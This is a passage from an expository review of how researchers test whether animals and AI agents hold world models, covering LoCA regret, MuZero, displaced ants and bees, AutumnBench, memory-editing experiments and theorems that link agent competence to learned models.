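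*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) adapted these ideas into the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test for trained agents. The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. At first, reaching T1 earns 4 points and reaching T2 earns 2, so from most places the agent should head for T1. Once the agent has learned this, the reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent then trains only in a small area around T1, which it cannot leave without ending the episode. Finally, it starts from the middle, where a good planner would immediately head for T2.

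An agent that doesn't reach T2 in time can keep training throughout the environment. Its regret over this period is the fraction of runs that fail to reach T2 in time at each check, multiplied by the number of training steps between checks and summed over all checks. In a small grid world, a planner that used its model to work out the value of every square had zero regret, even when it learned the model at a tenth of the usual speed. Sarsa, a model-free method, had a regret of 14,920 steps. An agent that had the same model as the planner but updated only the value of its current square had a regret of 1,720 steps.

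The most notable result concerned MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model and uses it to search ahead, and that had set records on Atari games. Van Seijen and colleagues tested an open-source version on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. MuZero's best regret was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free method, and 0 for an ideal planner. MuZero still failed to turn towards T2 straight away, even though it was planning with a learned model.

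Two years later, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, argued that regret was a poor measure of how close an agent comes to ideal planning. Nearly any learning agent will adapt once it can explore everywhere, and good exploration or a good representation of the environment can speed this up without a model. Their revised test measures only whether the agent can reach nearly the best possible score across the whole environment while it is still training near T1. If the agent never did well on the original task, the test is inconclusive.

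Wan and colleagues compared three small agents that all learned models and did about equally well before the change, but only one adapted. It predicted one step ahead and updated the values of randomly chosen squares, so what it learned about T1 could affect values everywhere. Another made the same predictions but updated only its current square, so only the values near T1 changed. The third predicted two steps ahead, but its predictions were right only if it kept behaving as it had before the change, a weakness it shares with the successor representation. Both failing agents scored less than Sarsa after the change. They mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing, while Sarsa kept walking to T1 for 1 point.

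MuZero updates its value estimates only along paths it has taken, so new values don't spread beyond them. The researchers think this is partly why it adapted poorly. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two other systems that learn models, also adapted poorly when they had to steer a simulated arm from camera images. An agent can therefore fail this kind of test even if it has a model, because the model may be out of date away from the change or the agent may not use it to revise its other choices.

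These failures are specific to certain agent designs, and later work overcame some of them. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trace the problem largely to the store of past experiences that such agents learn from. A large store still contains old visits to T1 worth 4 points, which interfere with the new ones. A small store fills up with new visits to T1, so the agent forgets what it knew about T2. Alver and colleagues gave agents separate models for different parts of the environment. When a reward looks wrong, the agent clears the old experiences for that part only and retrains the model there.

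With this change, versions of PlaNet, Dreamer and a deep-learning form of Dyna adapted successfully. Alver and colleagues also introduced harder tests with random variation in the rewards. In one, the area around T1 becomes slippery after the reward changes, so the transitions change too. But the agents divided up the environment partly by the rewards they found there, which suits a test built around a change in one reward. It is less clear how well they would adapt if the same kind of reward appeared in many places and changed in only one.

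### Planning without an explicit model

MuZero's designers gave it a model, but an agent trained with a "model-free" method may also develop something like one, because the term describes how a network is trained and doesn't settle what it stores. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report a case of this in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, presented at NeurIPS. They used a standard model-free method to train a recurrent neural network, which has memory, to survive on a 96-by-96 grid by finding food and water and avoiding predators. The food grew in scattered patches that ran out and slowly recovered, and whenever the agent died it started again in a new layout.

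The agent began each life by looping out from its starting point, each time in a new direction. Once it had explored most of the area, it moved more directly between patches it had already found. It was more likely to return to patches it had visited recently or that had provided a lot of food. Agents without memory did not survive for long.

To look for planning, the researchers trained a separate decoder to predict the agent's future position from its internal state. The decoder was accurate at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues call a strong indicator of planning. Nobody had trained the agent to plan or to predict what would happen next. But it had received extra training in tracking its position relative to its starting point, so its knowledge of space did not come only from searching for food.

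The decoder's success is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem. If the agent heads for a familiar patch out of habit, its current position and direction could be enough to predict where it will be. Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept that it is very hard to distinguish a planned route from a simple rule from behaviour alone, which is why they looked inside the network.

To extend the tests described above, an experimenter could let the agent learn several patches, then block its usual route to one of them and let it see the obstacle only from close by. If it later set off from far away along a good detour on its first attempt, habit would be a much less likely explanation. The experimenter could also use the decoder to check whether the agent's predicted position had shifted to the new route before it started to move.

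## What happened when animals and trained agents were moved?

Biologists have often caught animals partway through a journey and released them elsewhere, and AI researchers have begun to change environments that agents have already explored. Most of these experiments have no native for comparison, so they don't measure a transplant gap, but they can show that stored information misled an animal or agent or failed to help it.

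### Desert ants

*Cataglyphis* ants may search for food more than a hundred metres from their nest and then run straight back. They rely heavily on path integration, adding up the direction and length of each stretch of the walk. Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues explain in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (2024) that an ant gets its direction from the sky, the earth's magnetic field and the wind, and its distance from its own steps and the apparent movement of the ground. The running total gives the ant its home vector, the direction and distance back to the nest. An ant that has walked 6 metres east and 8 metres north has a home vector of (−6, −8), so its nest is 10 metres away.

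*Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* describes the basic experiment. The researchers put biscuit crumbs 10 metres from a nest in a Tunisian salt pan, caught ants there, and released them with a crumb in a test field about 100 metres away. The ants immediately ran the 10 metres that would have taken them home if they had not been moved. If someone had carried the ant in the example 100 metres east, it would have stopped 100 metres east of its nest.

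Ants that have been moved follow their home vector, a running estimate of the direction and distance to the nest, even when better information is available. Voegeli and colleagues cite an experiment in which Knaden and Wehner carried ants from the food to their own nest entrance, where they could smell the nest and see familiar landmarks and nestmates. The ants hurried away in the direction that would have led home from the food. An ant's home vector resets to zero only once the ant is inside the nest, whether it walked in or the experimenter forced it in.

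A more informative comparison keeps the release site the same and varies the stored vector. In *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience*, researchers caught some ants at a feeder, some halfway home and some just before they entered the nest, with about 8, 4 and 0 metres left to run. When released in an unfamiliar place, ants with more of their vector left ran farther in the homeward direction. Reactive controllers in the same surroundings would not have shown this pattern, so the ants must have retained information from their interrupted journeys.

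In the same experiment, among ants with some of their vector left, experienced ants ran a shorter distance than naïve ones. The experienced ants may have noticed that the surroundings didn't match their usual route and started searching sooner, in which case knowing more about their old environment helped them make a smaller mistake in the new one.

None of this requires a map. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* reports that most researchers expect a map to place several locations in one coordinate system, so that an animal can work out a path between any two of them. A home vector holds only one direction and one distance. An animal could use it to predict that a 10-metre run will end at the nest, but not to predict what lies on the way or where anything else is. The vector resembles the number I in the heating controller, which was useful only together with a built-in rule.

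The move also changes less than a full transplant would. The desert works the same way at both sites, but the ant's record of its own position becomes false. A native would be an ant that had walked from its nest to the release site, so its vector would lead it home. The experiments compare displaced ants with one another, not with natives, and measure how far they run rather than how well they get home.

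### Honeybees that find their way after a move

A displaced bee can do more than follow a stored vector. In 2005, Randolf Menzel and colleagues tracked bees that had spent several days learning the landscape around their hive. They used harmonic radar, which follows an insect carrying a small transponder. They trained the bees to visit a feeder several hundred metres away, caught them as they were about to leave, carried them in a dark box to another part of the area and released them.

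Suppose the feeder is 400 metres east of the hive and the release site is 300 metres north of the feeder. A bee first flies 400 metres west, as if nobody had moved it, and ends up 300 metres north of the hive. It then searches in widening loops. Eventually, most bees fly straight to the hive, while others fly to the feeder first and then home. In *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight*, Menzel's group reports that these straight flights covered several hundred metres and began where the bee could see neither the hive nor the feeder.

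Menzel and colleagues concluded that the bees had used a map-like memory to work out where they were and calculate a course from there. *Navigation outside of the box*, a 2014 review that Menzel co-wrote, says the radar tracks demonstrated map-like behaviour.

The bee first flew west because it was using misleading information, as the ants did. It could later fly home because it also had useful information, since it was still inside the landscape it had explored. A single score, such as the time taken to reach the hive, would combine the two effects. The experiment also lacks a native, which would be a bee that had flown to the release site itself and so had a correct home vector when it left.

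### Can separate vectors explain the flights?

Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built a simulated insect to test whether it could make the same flights without a map. Its memory included a path integrator and a set of landmarks, each linked to a compass direction. When the insect came close enough to a landmark it recognised, it travelled in the linked direction until it met another landmark or had gone a certain distance, and then path integration took over again.

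The simulated insect also had an "inbound" and an "outbound" state, which suppressed each other. A landmark learned on the way home affected its behaviour only in the inbound state. Each memory produced a direction, and the insect usually followed the strongest one. It couldn't combine two landmark memories to calculate a new route, and it had no record of the landmarks' order.

When Cruse and Wehner released this insect north of the feeder, it flew its home vector, searched, came across a familiar landmark by chance, and followed the direction linked to that landmark home. In the example above, a bee 300 metres north of the hive would only need to remember to fly south from a certain clump of trees.

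The bees that went to the feeder first are harder to explain. Cruse and Wehner suggest that the inbound and outbound states were both active and alternated, so that a landmark directed the bee home while the path integrator directed it towards the food. But the path integrator doesn't register the move, so in the example it would guide the bee east to the release site, 300 metres north of the feeder. The bee would reach the feeder only if its southward and eastward flights happened to combine in about the right proportions. Cruse and Wehner also mention a reviewer's simpler suggestion, that the bee found a landmark from its outward route that led to the feeder. They don't know why the outbound state would be active in these bees.

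The simulation shows that separate memories can produce most of the observed behaviour, but it doesn't show that bees have only such memories. Cruse and Wehner chose the landmarks and switched the memories on and off by hand, and didn't simulate learning. They argue that the more complex hypothesis of a map is unnecessary if a simpler system can produce the behaviour.

### Shortcuts and newer evidence

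Cruse and Wehner's model produced a new shortcut between two familiar places without a map, and in an experiment later published by Voegeli and colleagues, real ants did the same. Researchers have often treated such shortcuts as evidence of a map. The ants learned to visit two feeders at the ends of separate channels. Feeder A was 4.5 metres from the nest and feeder B was 5.7 metres from it, in directions 45 degrees apart, so the feeders were 4.1 metres from each other. The channel walls hid the landscape and all but a strip of sky. After ten training runs, the researchers removed the feeders, let each ant return to where A had been, and opened a new channel that led both ways from that spot, one way towards B.

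Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on B's side. If each ant had chosen a side at random with equal odds, 40 or more would have chosen B's side less than 1% of the time. Among 17 ants that had learned only about A, 8 first turned on the left and 9 on the right. The narrow strip of sky distorted the ants' compass by an amount that depended on the time of day. The researchers calculated that this should have made the feeders seem between 2.3 and 5.7 metres apart. The ants concentrated their search closer to where B should have seemed to be than to where it was, which is strong evidence that they were using path integration.

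If the nest is at (0, 0), A is at (0, 4.5) and B is at about (4.0, 4.0), the ant could get from A to B using a stored vector R_B for feeder B and a current vector C for its own position. It would walk in the direction of R_B − C until the difference is zero. At A, C is (0, 4.5), so the difference is (4.0, −0.5), which points straight to B. The ant would never have to calculate a route from one stored place to the other, because it gets C from its own walk from the nest.

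Carrying an ant from the nest to A would distinguish this explanation from a map. The ant's C would still be zero, so under this explanation it would run (4.0, 4.0) and end up 4.5 metres beyond B. An ant that recognised A and had a map would go straight to B. Voegeli and colleagues point out that nobody has done this experiment with ants or bees under well-controlled conditions, with landmarks to identify A and B. They mention that unpublished preliminary experiments with ants gave negative results.

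Bumblebees may have part of what a map built from vectors would need. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees could keep several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place to head home. They regard both abilities as basic requirements for such a map. Voegeli and colleagues hesitate to credit desert ants with even this kind of map, because there is no evidence yet that ants link stored vectors to any familiar place except the nest.

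Researchers still dispute whether honeybees have a map. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, proposes that their memories of the landscape form a network of places. *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation* also favours a map, but acknowledges that its experiments can't rule out a separate homing vector for each place. It calls the map the simpler explanation, while Cruse and Wehner call the opposite view simpler, so simplicity is unlikely to settle the dispute. Evidence from the insect brain hasn't settled it yet either. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* notes that nobody has found cells in insects like those that support the case for maps in vertebrates, but that an insect map might use quite different cells.

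The two kinds of memory differ most when an animal has to reach a goal for which it has no stored vector. A bee with a home vector for each of 20 landmarks can get home from any of them, but it would need 20 more vectors to reach a feeder from them. With the same landmarks on a map, it could in principle work out all 380 one-way routes between them. The most useful experiment would therefore release a bee at a landmark and give it a reason to visit a place it had never flown to from there. If the bee couldn't see its goal and hadn't tracked its own position on the way to the landmark, an immediate straight flight would be hard to explain with separate vectors.

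According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, when migrating birds are displaced, first-time migrants keep flying in their original compass direction, while experienced migrants change course and head for their usual destination. Researchers think the experienced birds have some sense of where they are. If birds were scored by their final distance from the usual destination, the move would lower the experienced birds' scores less.

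### Exploring one world and acting in another

With artificial agents, the experimenter can control both the exploration and the change. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose a two-phase procedure called WorldTest. An agent first explores an environment without any reward. It can reset the environment at any time, and it decides when to stop exploring. It then enters a related environment with a definite goal, and is scored only on its behaviour there. The agent knows the kind of task in advance, but not the details.

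Warrier and colleagues used this procedure to build AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds that include simulated plant growth and the strategy game Nim. Each world comes with three tasks:

- In the prediction task, the agent watches a sequence of partly hidden images and picks the missing part of the last one from six options.
- In the change-detection task, one rule of the world changes during the scored phase, and the agent has to report the step at which it happened. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
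- In the planning task, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset the world.

The change-detection task is the closest to a transplant because the rules change while the agent still remembers the old ones. But the agent scores by noticing the change, whereas in a transplant test it scores by performing well despite the change. An agent could notice the change at once but not know how to act under the new rules, or adapt to the new rules but misjudge when they began.

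The researchers tested 517 people and five AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better in every environment and on every type of task, and Warrier and colleagues describe the human scores as near-optimal. However, the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. On the planning task, which is scored 0 or 1, five successes in 20 attempts would be enough for a human score of 1. The models were therefore compared with a good human attempt, and the average person's lead would have been smaller. The results also don't cover the newer models that have since replaced these five.

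How the people and models explored may be more informative than their scores. Resets and deliberate waiting each made up about 12.5% of the different actions people tried, but together they made up less than 7% for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. People also tended to repeat similar actions before and after a reset, as someone would when checking a hypothesis. Warrier and colleagues stress that the link between resets and better scores is only a correlation.

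The models also often failed to revise the rules they had learned. Some identified a contradiction between an old rule and what they saw in the scored phase, but still used that rule in their answer. In a transplant test, the resulting loss would count as misleading knowledge. Measuring it would require natives of the changed world. It would also require fresh agents, because a model may have learned how Nim works before the experiment.

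Asking an agent questions can reveal what it knows without moving it. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, had language-model agents do tasks in text-based worlds, then asked them where objects were and how rooms connected. When each agent kept its full history, GPT-5.1 completed 69% of its tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B completed 34% and answered 59% correctly. The comparison is rough because, depending on where an agent had been, the right answer could be that it had no way of knowing. But it suggests that agents that complete more tasks don't always know their world more accurately.

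### What the choice of comparison changes

Sinha's *MapShift* is a benchmark for changes made after exploration. An agent explores a world without reward. The experimenter then changes the world's distances, the connections between its parts, its dynamics or the meaning of things in it, and tests the agent's planning, inference and adaptation. Sinha is concerned that testing an agent in the world it explored mixes up its memory of that world, its ability to revise its beliefs, and its ability to plan with the revised beliefs.

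In a deterministic diagnostic, Sinha measured how much an agent gained from updating its beliefs. The advantage was 0.102 in the unchanged world, 0.304 when the connections had changed, and 0.724 when the meanings had changed. The choice of test also reversed some rankings on the planning tasks. These figures show how much a comparison can depend on the test, but not how well any particular trained agent adapts. They also don't show whether the changed world is simply harder than the unchanged one, which testing a native of the changed world would show.

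*MAP* (2026) moves the objects that a language-model agent needs while the agent is still working, at a random step in its task. It compares the agent's success rate with and without the change, counts how many steps the agent takes afterwards, and records whether it goes to at least one other location. The timing closely matches that of a transplant. But an agent that was about to visit another room anyway would count as having re-explored, even if it hadn't noticed the change. A lower success rate could also mean that the new location was harder to reach. *MAP* lacks a comparison with an agent that had worked for the same number of steps in a world where the objects were in their new places from the start.

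### Freezing the memory and resetting the world

An agent that has played the video game Minecraft for an hour may do better because it has learned something or because it still has an axe. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities. An agent first gathers experience on one set of tasks. The researchers then freeze any memory it has formed, reset the world and the agent's possessions, and give it a new task. Only the memory carries over, so neither an axe nor a good starting position can explain a difference in score.

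They compared four versions of the agent on each new task: one with no earlier memory, one with memories of related tasks, one with memories of unrelated tasks, and one with memories of related tasks in a shuffled order. Related tasks needed similar preparation but ended with a different object or tool. The table shows the average share of stages completed over five runs.

| New task | No memory | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled |
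|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting with another kind of wood | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Making another wooden tool | 0.320 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| Making another stone tool | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

Related experience didn't improve this score on any of the tasks. To allow for the general effect of having a memory, Song and colleagues also subtracted the average of the unrelated and shuffled scores from the related score. This gives 0.400 − (0.200 + 0.500)/2 = 0.05 for the wood task and 0 for both tool tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the wood task runs from −0.72 to 0.82. The whole gain came from a single run, without which the figure would be −0.19.

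On both tool tasks, all three agents with a memory did worse on average than the agent without one. An irrelevant memory may hurt performance, or the difference could be chance, since there were only five runs.

The agents may also have had little to remember. While gathering related experience, they completed on average only 8% to 15% of the stages. In separate tests of basic ability, many agents failed before making any sticks, one of the first steps towards a tool. An agent that can't reliably collect wood has few chances to show that it remembers how to make a pickaxe. Song and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out gains with a different agent, memory or set of tasks.

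The agent without a memory corresponds to the transplant test's fresh agent, and the other three correspond to moved agents with different pasts. The benchmark has no native agent that had spent the same number of steps on the new task. Unlike a transplant, it also freezes the memory. This stops an agent from hiding an early mistake through later updates, but it also prevents a good learner from correcting the mistake.

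### Deleting one item from memory

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) instead left the world alone and edited what the agent remembered. They connected an AI coding assistant to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. In the main experiment, 13 copies of the agent, all running Claude Opus 4.7, spent 30 hours there without an assigned task. Every hour, the researchers restored the island and cleared the agent's working context. The agent kept only its files, which included a log of past events and a list of facts and techniques.

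Each agent then had an hour for each of four goals, and the researchers compared these agents with 13 whose memory files were still blank. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the inexperienced ones. Experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the inexperienced ones. The neural network's weights were the same in every agent, so any benefit of the 30 hours must have come from the files.

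Cloos and colleagues tested which parts of the files mattered by deleting every mention of one item and running the edited and intact agents five times on each goal. Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers of five, but throwing the rock hard enough produces more cubes. When the researchers deleted this technique from one agent's files, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two. Its scores on the other three goals didn't change significantly.

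Another agent had written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent was one of the worst tower builders in its group. After the researchers deleted the belief, it built significantly taller towers. Nobody had moved this agent, so misleading knowledge can come from a mistake made in an agent's own environment as well as from a change of environment.

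The third deletion removed another agent's discovery that a block goes much higher if the thrower jumps first, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed. Without this technique, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the highest point. But it got more objects up there when the goal was to collect as many as possible, perhaps because it went back to carrying and placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

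In each of these comparisons, the two agents face the same task in the same world and differ only in what they remember, as the two terms of a transplant gap do:

effect of an item = V(B, s, m) − V(B, s, m without the item).

For the rock technique, the difference is 6 − 2 = 4 towers. A transplant gap reflects every difference between the native's memory and the moved agent's, whereas deleting a single item isolates the effect of that item. The ant experiments similarly compare ants with 8 metres and 0 metres of their vector left, but experimenters can't edit an ant's memory as precisely as a text file.

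The evidence for selective effects is still limited. The researchers chose the three agents and the items to delete. With five runs on each side and no ties, a difference is significant at the 5% level in their statistical test only if at most 2 of the 25 possible pairings of an edited run with an intact run show the opposite difference. The test could therefore easily have missed a moderate loss on one of the other goals. Deleting an unrelated entry of the same length would be a useful control for whether the editing itself did harm.

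The deletions also don't show how the agents used what they had written. A note that a hard throw of the rock produces more cubes lets an agent predict the result of an action, so it counts as part of a learned model. But the agent might follow the note without planning, by throwing the rock whenever it needs to build towers. Deleting the note would make it build fewer towers whether or not it had used the note to plan.

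## Can any behavioural test prove that a model is there?

In the simulated island study, the researchers could read and edit an agent's notes. An experimenter who can't look inside an agent can observe only its behaviour, and a list of ready-made actions could produce any behaviour that a model produces in a finite test.

In the two-lever game, the committing agent's choice on each pull depends only on the rewards so far, and before pull t there are 2^(t−1) possible records of rewards. A programmer could list the agent's choice for every record in a 20-step game in a table of 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 rows, which would take up about 131 kilobytes at one bit per row. An agent that follows the table only has to keep its place in it and look up the next action. It pulls the same levers as the committing agent in every environment, so its transplant gap is also 10.

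The same construction works for a planner or any other agent, as long as the test has a limited number of steps and possible observations. If the original agent acts partly at random, the rows list the probabilities of its actions, and the table also needs rows for different past actions. An agent that follows the table has a record of everything that has happened to it, in the form of its place in the table, but it cannot turn that record into a prediction, so it has no model in the sense used here.

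### Block's machine and Garrabrant's question

The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known version of this argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that takes part in typed conversations of limited length. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that fits within the limit. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass any conversational test of that length, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

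Block knew that nobody could build such a machine, because there are far too many possible conversations to store. He said his argument only needed the machine to be possible in principle, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But an experimenter testing a real agent may reasonably rule out tables that are too large to exist.

Scott Garrabrant asked a related question in *Does Agent-like Behavior Imply Agent-like Architecture?* (2019). He left both terms undefined and expected the answer to be mostly no, but thought that trying to make the claim true might show how to define them. He did not count a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because finding a table with the right entries might itself require an agent. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process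 brought the program to our attention.

This helps less with a transplant test, which is meant to show what an agent learned during the task. Whoever filled in the million rows of the lever table may have had an excellent model of both environments, but the agent that follows the table formed no model of its own.

### How much does size rule out?

The lever table is small because each pull has only two possible results. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, a table needs 10^20 entries for the last step alone, one for each possible history. At one byte each, these would fill a hundred million one-terabyte drives. If an agent fits on an ordinary computer and responds sensibly to any of those histories, it isn't looking up a separate entry for each one.

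However, a table needs rows only for histories that can occur in the test. If the designer of the lever agent knows in advance that the experimenter will run one native in B and move one agent from A to B after step 10, the table has to cover only two sequences of rewards. They share the first row, because neither agent has yet seen a reward, and need 19 more rows each, so a table of 39 rows would reproduce the committing agent's gap exactly. The size of the required table can protect the test only if the experimenter chooses from many environments and moments for the move, and the designer does not know the choice beforehand.

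Ruling out a lookup table also doesn't prove that an agent has a model. The agent that switches levers after a miss fits in a few lines of code and handles every possible sequence of rewards, yet it has no model. A short program must use some regularity in its inputs, but that regularity may be very simple.

### What an agent needs as its environment grows

A recent proof makes the size argument more precise by using a sequence of growing environments. Each environment keeps all the states, transitions and goals of the one before and adds new ones, but the old states never lead to the new ones. A policy's performance is its chance of success, summed over every pair of goal and starting state. The policy's robustness is how quickly this sum rises as the environment grows.

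Here, a lookup table lists actions for a finite number of inputs and gives one default action for all others. An input consists of the goal and the history so far, including the starting state. The table can therefore cover only a fixed number, C, of combinations of goal and starting state. On every other combination it repeats its default action, so

performance of the table ≤ performance of the default action + C.

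If a policy's lead over every constant action grows without limit, the policy can't be such a table.

To reach a conclusion about internal structure, the proof assumes that the policy runs on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine reads the input one symbol at a time, changing state as it goes, and takes the action attached to the state where it stops. If only one action had infinitely many inputs leading to it, the policy would be a lookup table with that action as the default. A policy that is not a lookup table must therefore have at least two actions with infinitely many inputs each.

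With a fixed number of states, the machine can handle infinitely many inputs only by revisiting some states. For each of those actions, it must contain a loop that it can repeat any number of times before stopping at that action. (One loop can serve both actions if it passes through a state for each.) A lookup table has such a loop only for its default action.

Suppose each stage of growth adds ten houses. Five have red walls and food behind the left door, and five have blue walls and food behind the right door. After n stages, an agent that always goes left succeeds in 5n houses. A table that covers 100 particular houses can add at most 100 to that total. An agent that goes left at red walls and right at blue ones succeeds in all 10n houses, so it must have the loops.

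But this agent is a reactive controller. It has more structure than a table because it responds to a pattern that many inputs share, yet its transplant gap is zero. The proof is also limited to finite automata, and extending it to more powerful machines remains future work.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can pursue many different goals in one environment. They show how an outsider could work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

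The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, has at least two possible actions, and doesn't choose at random. Its policy takes in both the history and a goal. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state next, or to reach it eventually. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

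The theorem also requires the agent to be competent, which Richens and colleagues measure by regret. If the best possible policy achieves a goal with probability V* and the agent achieves it with probability V, then

regret = 1 − V/V*.

An agent that succeeds 72% of the time when 80% is possible has a regret of 0.1. (In the LoCA test described earlier, regret was measured in training steps.) The agent's regret must be at most δ for every goal up to depth n.

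Suppose a householder's boiler lights on 35% of presses of the ignition button. The householder switches it off after each success, so every press starts from the same state. An outsider who doesn't know the 35% figure gives the householder a goal that can be met in two ways. The householder can open the left cupboard and then have the boiler light on at most r of the next 20 presses, or open the right cupboard and then have it light on more than r. The cupboards don't affect the boiler and only show which option the householder has chosen.

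The binomial distribution gives the best chance of achieving each option. The table shows these values near the point where the better choice changes, along with the regret from choosing the worse option.

| r | At most r successes | More than r successes | Better cupboard | Regret from the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | Right | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | Right | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | Left | 0.34 |
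| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | Left | 0.69 |

The outsider repeats the question for each r from 0 to 20 and finds the point where the householder changes cupboards. A perfect householder first opens the left cupboard at r = 7, so the outsider estimates the probability as 7/20 = 0.35. A householder whose regret is never above 0.2 must make the same choices, because each mistake in the table would cause a regret above 0.2. Even if the regret could be as high as 0.5, the householder could make mistakes only at r = 6 and r = 7, so the estimate would lie between 0.30 and 0.40.

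The outsider needs only the first action in each case and never has to watch the 20 presses. By asking similar questions about every state, action and next state, the outsider can build up a model of the whole environment. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)]).

Twenty presses correspond to a depth n of 41, because each press takes two sub-goals and the cupboard takes one. With p = 0.35 and a regret δ of 0.2, the error is guaranteed to be at most √(0.455/32), or about 0.12. Quadrupling n − 1 halves this limit. An agent with a regret of 0.9, which might succeed only a tenth as often as is possible, would need a depth of 321 for the same guarantee. Richens and colleagues prove a tighter bound for small regret and large depth, which shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

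The test can still miss rare events. If the boiler lit on fewer than about 3.4% of presses, 20 presses would be more likely to produce no successes than one or more. The householder would then open the left cupboard for every r, as if the boiler never lit. An agent can therefore be perfect at this depth without revealing whether a rare event is possible.

Agents whose goals end with the next step reveal even less. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy gives no useful bounds on any single transition probability, even if the agent always chooses the best action. It may have learned only which of two buttons is more likely to light the boiler, not how likely either is to do so.

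In an experiment, agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, which violates the theorem's assumption about regret. A simpler version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem's conditions therefore seem stricter than necessary, at least in a small environment.

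### Agents that choose at random

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that tossing a coin can hide an agent's ignorance only if the agent's regret can be as high as one half. The probabilities of the two options in each question add up to 1, so a coin toss succeeds half the time. This is always at least half of the best possible rate, and the agent's choices reveal nothing about the boiler.

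Below one half, the outsider can use the option the agent chooses more often. Cifuentes uses the numbers from the boiler example, with p = 0.35, 20 attempts and a regret of 0.2. The agent may lean towards the wrong option at 6 and 7, but not at 5 or 8. The estimate is 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35, depending on where the agent's preference changes. The guaranteed error is about 0.23, nearly twice the limit for an agent that doesn't randomize.

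Much simpler goals also suffice for agents that don't randomize. The outsider can offer a choice between the next r presses all succeeding and the next s presses all failing, which have probabilities p^r and (1 − p)^s. A perfect householder with the 35% boiler prefers two failures to one success, since 0.65² = 0.42 is more than 0.35, but prefers one success to three failures, since 0.65³ = 0.27 is less. From these two choices, the outsider can infer that p is between 0.318 and 0.382. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the general guarantee of Richens and colleagues.

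Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state. Even an agent that receives the same observation in every state must reveal the transition probabilities if its regret is low. It can achieve the goals by opening the right cupboard and then acting at random for as long as necessary, without ever finding out that it has succeeded. Only the first choice requires knowledge of the boiler. The result depends on stating the goals in terms of true states, which the agent may never observe. If the goals concerned observations instead, this agent could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the boiler. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

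### Bets about future observations

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets that the agent can check by observation. The agent predicts whether something will happen if it takes a given series of actions, such as whether the room will reach 18 degrees after an hour of heating. It then takes those actions and wins the bet if its prediction was right.

Let p be the probability of the event and m = |p − 1/2| the margin, or distance from an even bet. If the agent chooses the worse side with probability w, its regret is

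w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

For an event with a probability of 0.8, the margin is 0.3 and the multiplier is 0.75, so an agent whose regret on this bet is 0.03 can choose the wrong side only 4% of the time. If the probability is 0.51, choosing the wrong side every time produces a regret of only 0.04, so a low regret is almost no evidence that the agent knows which outcome is more likely.

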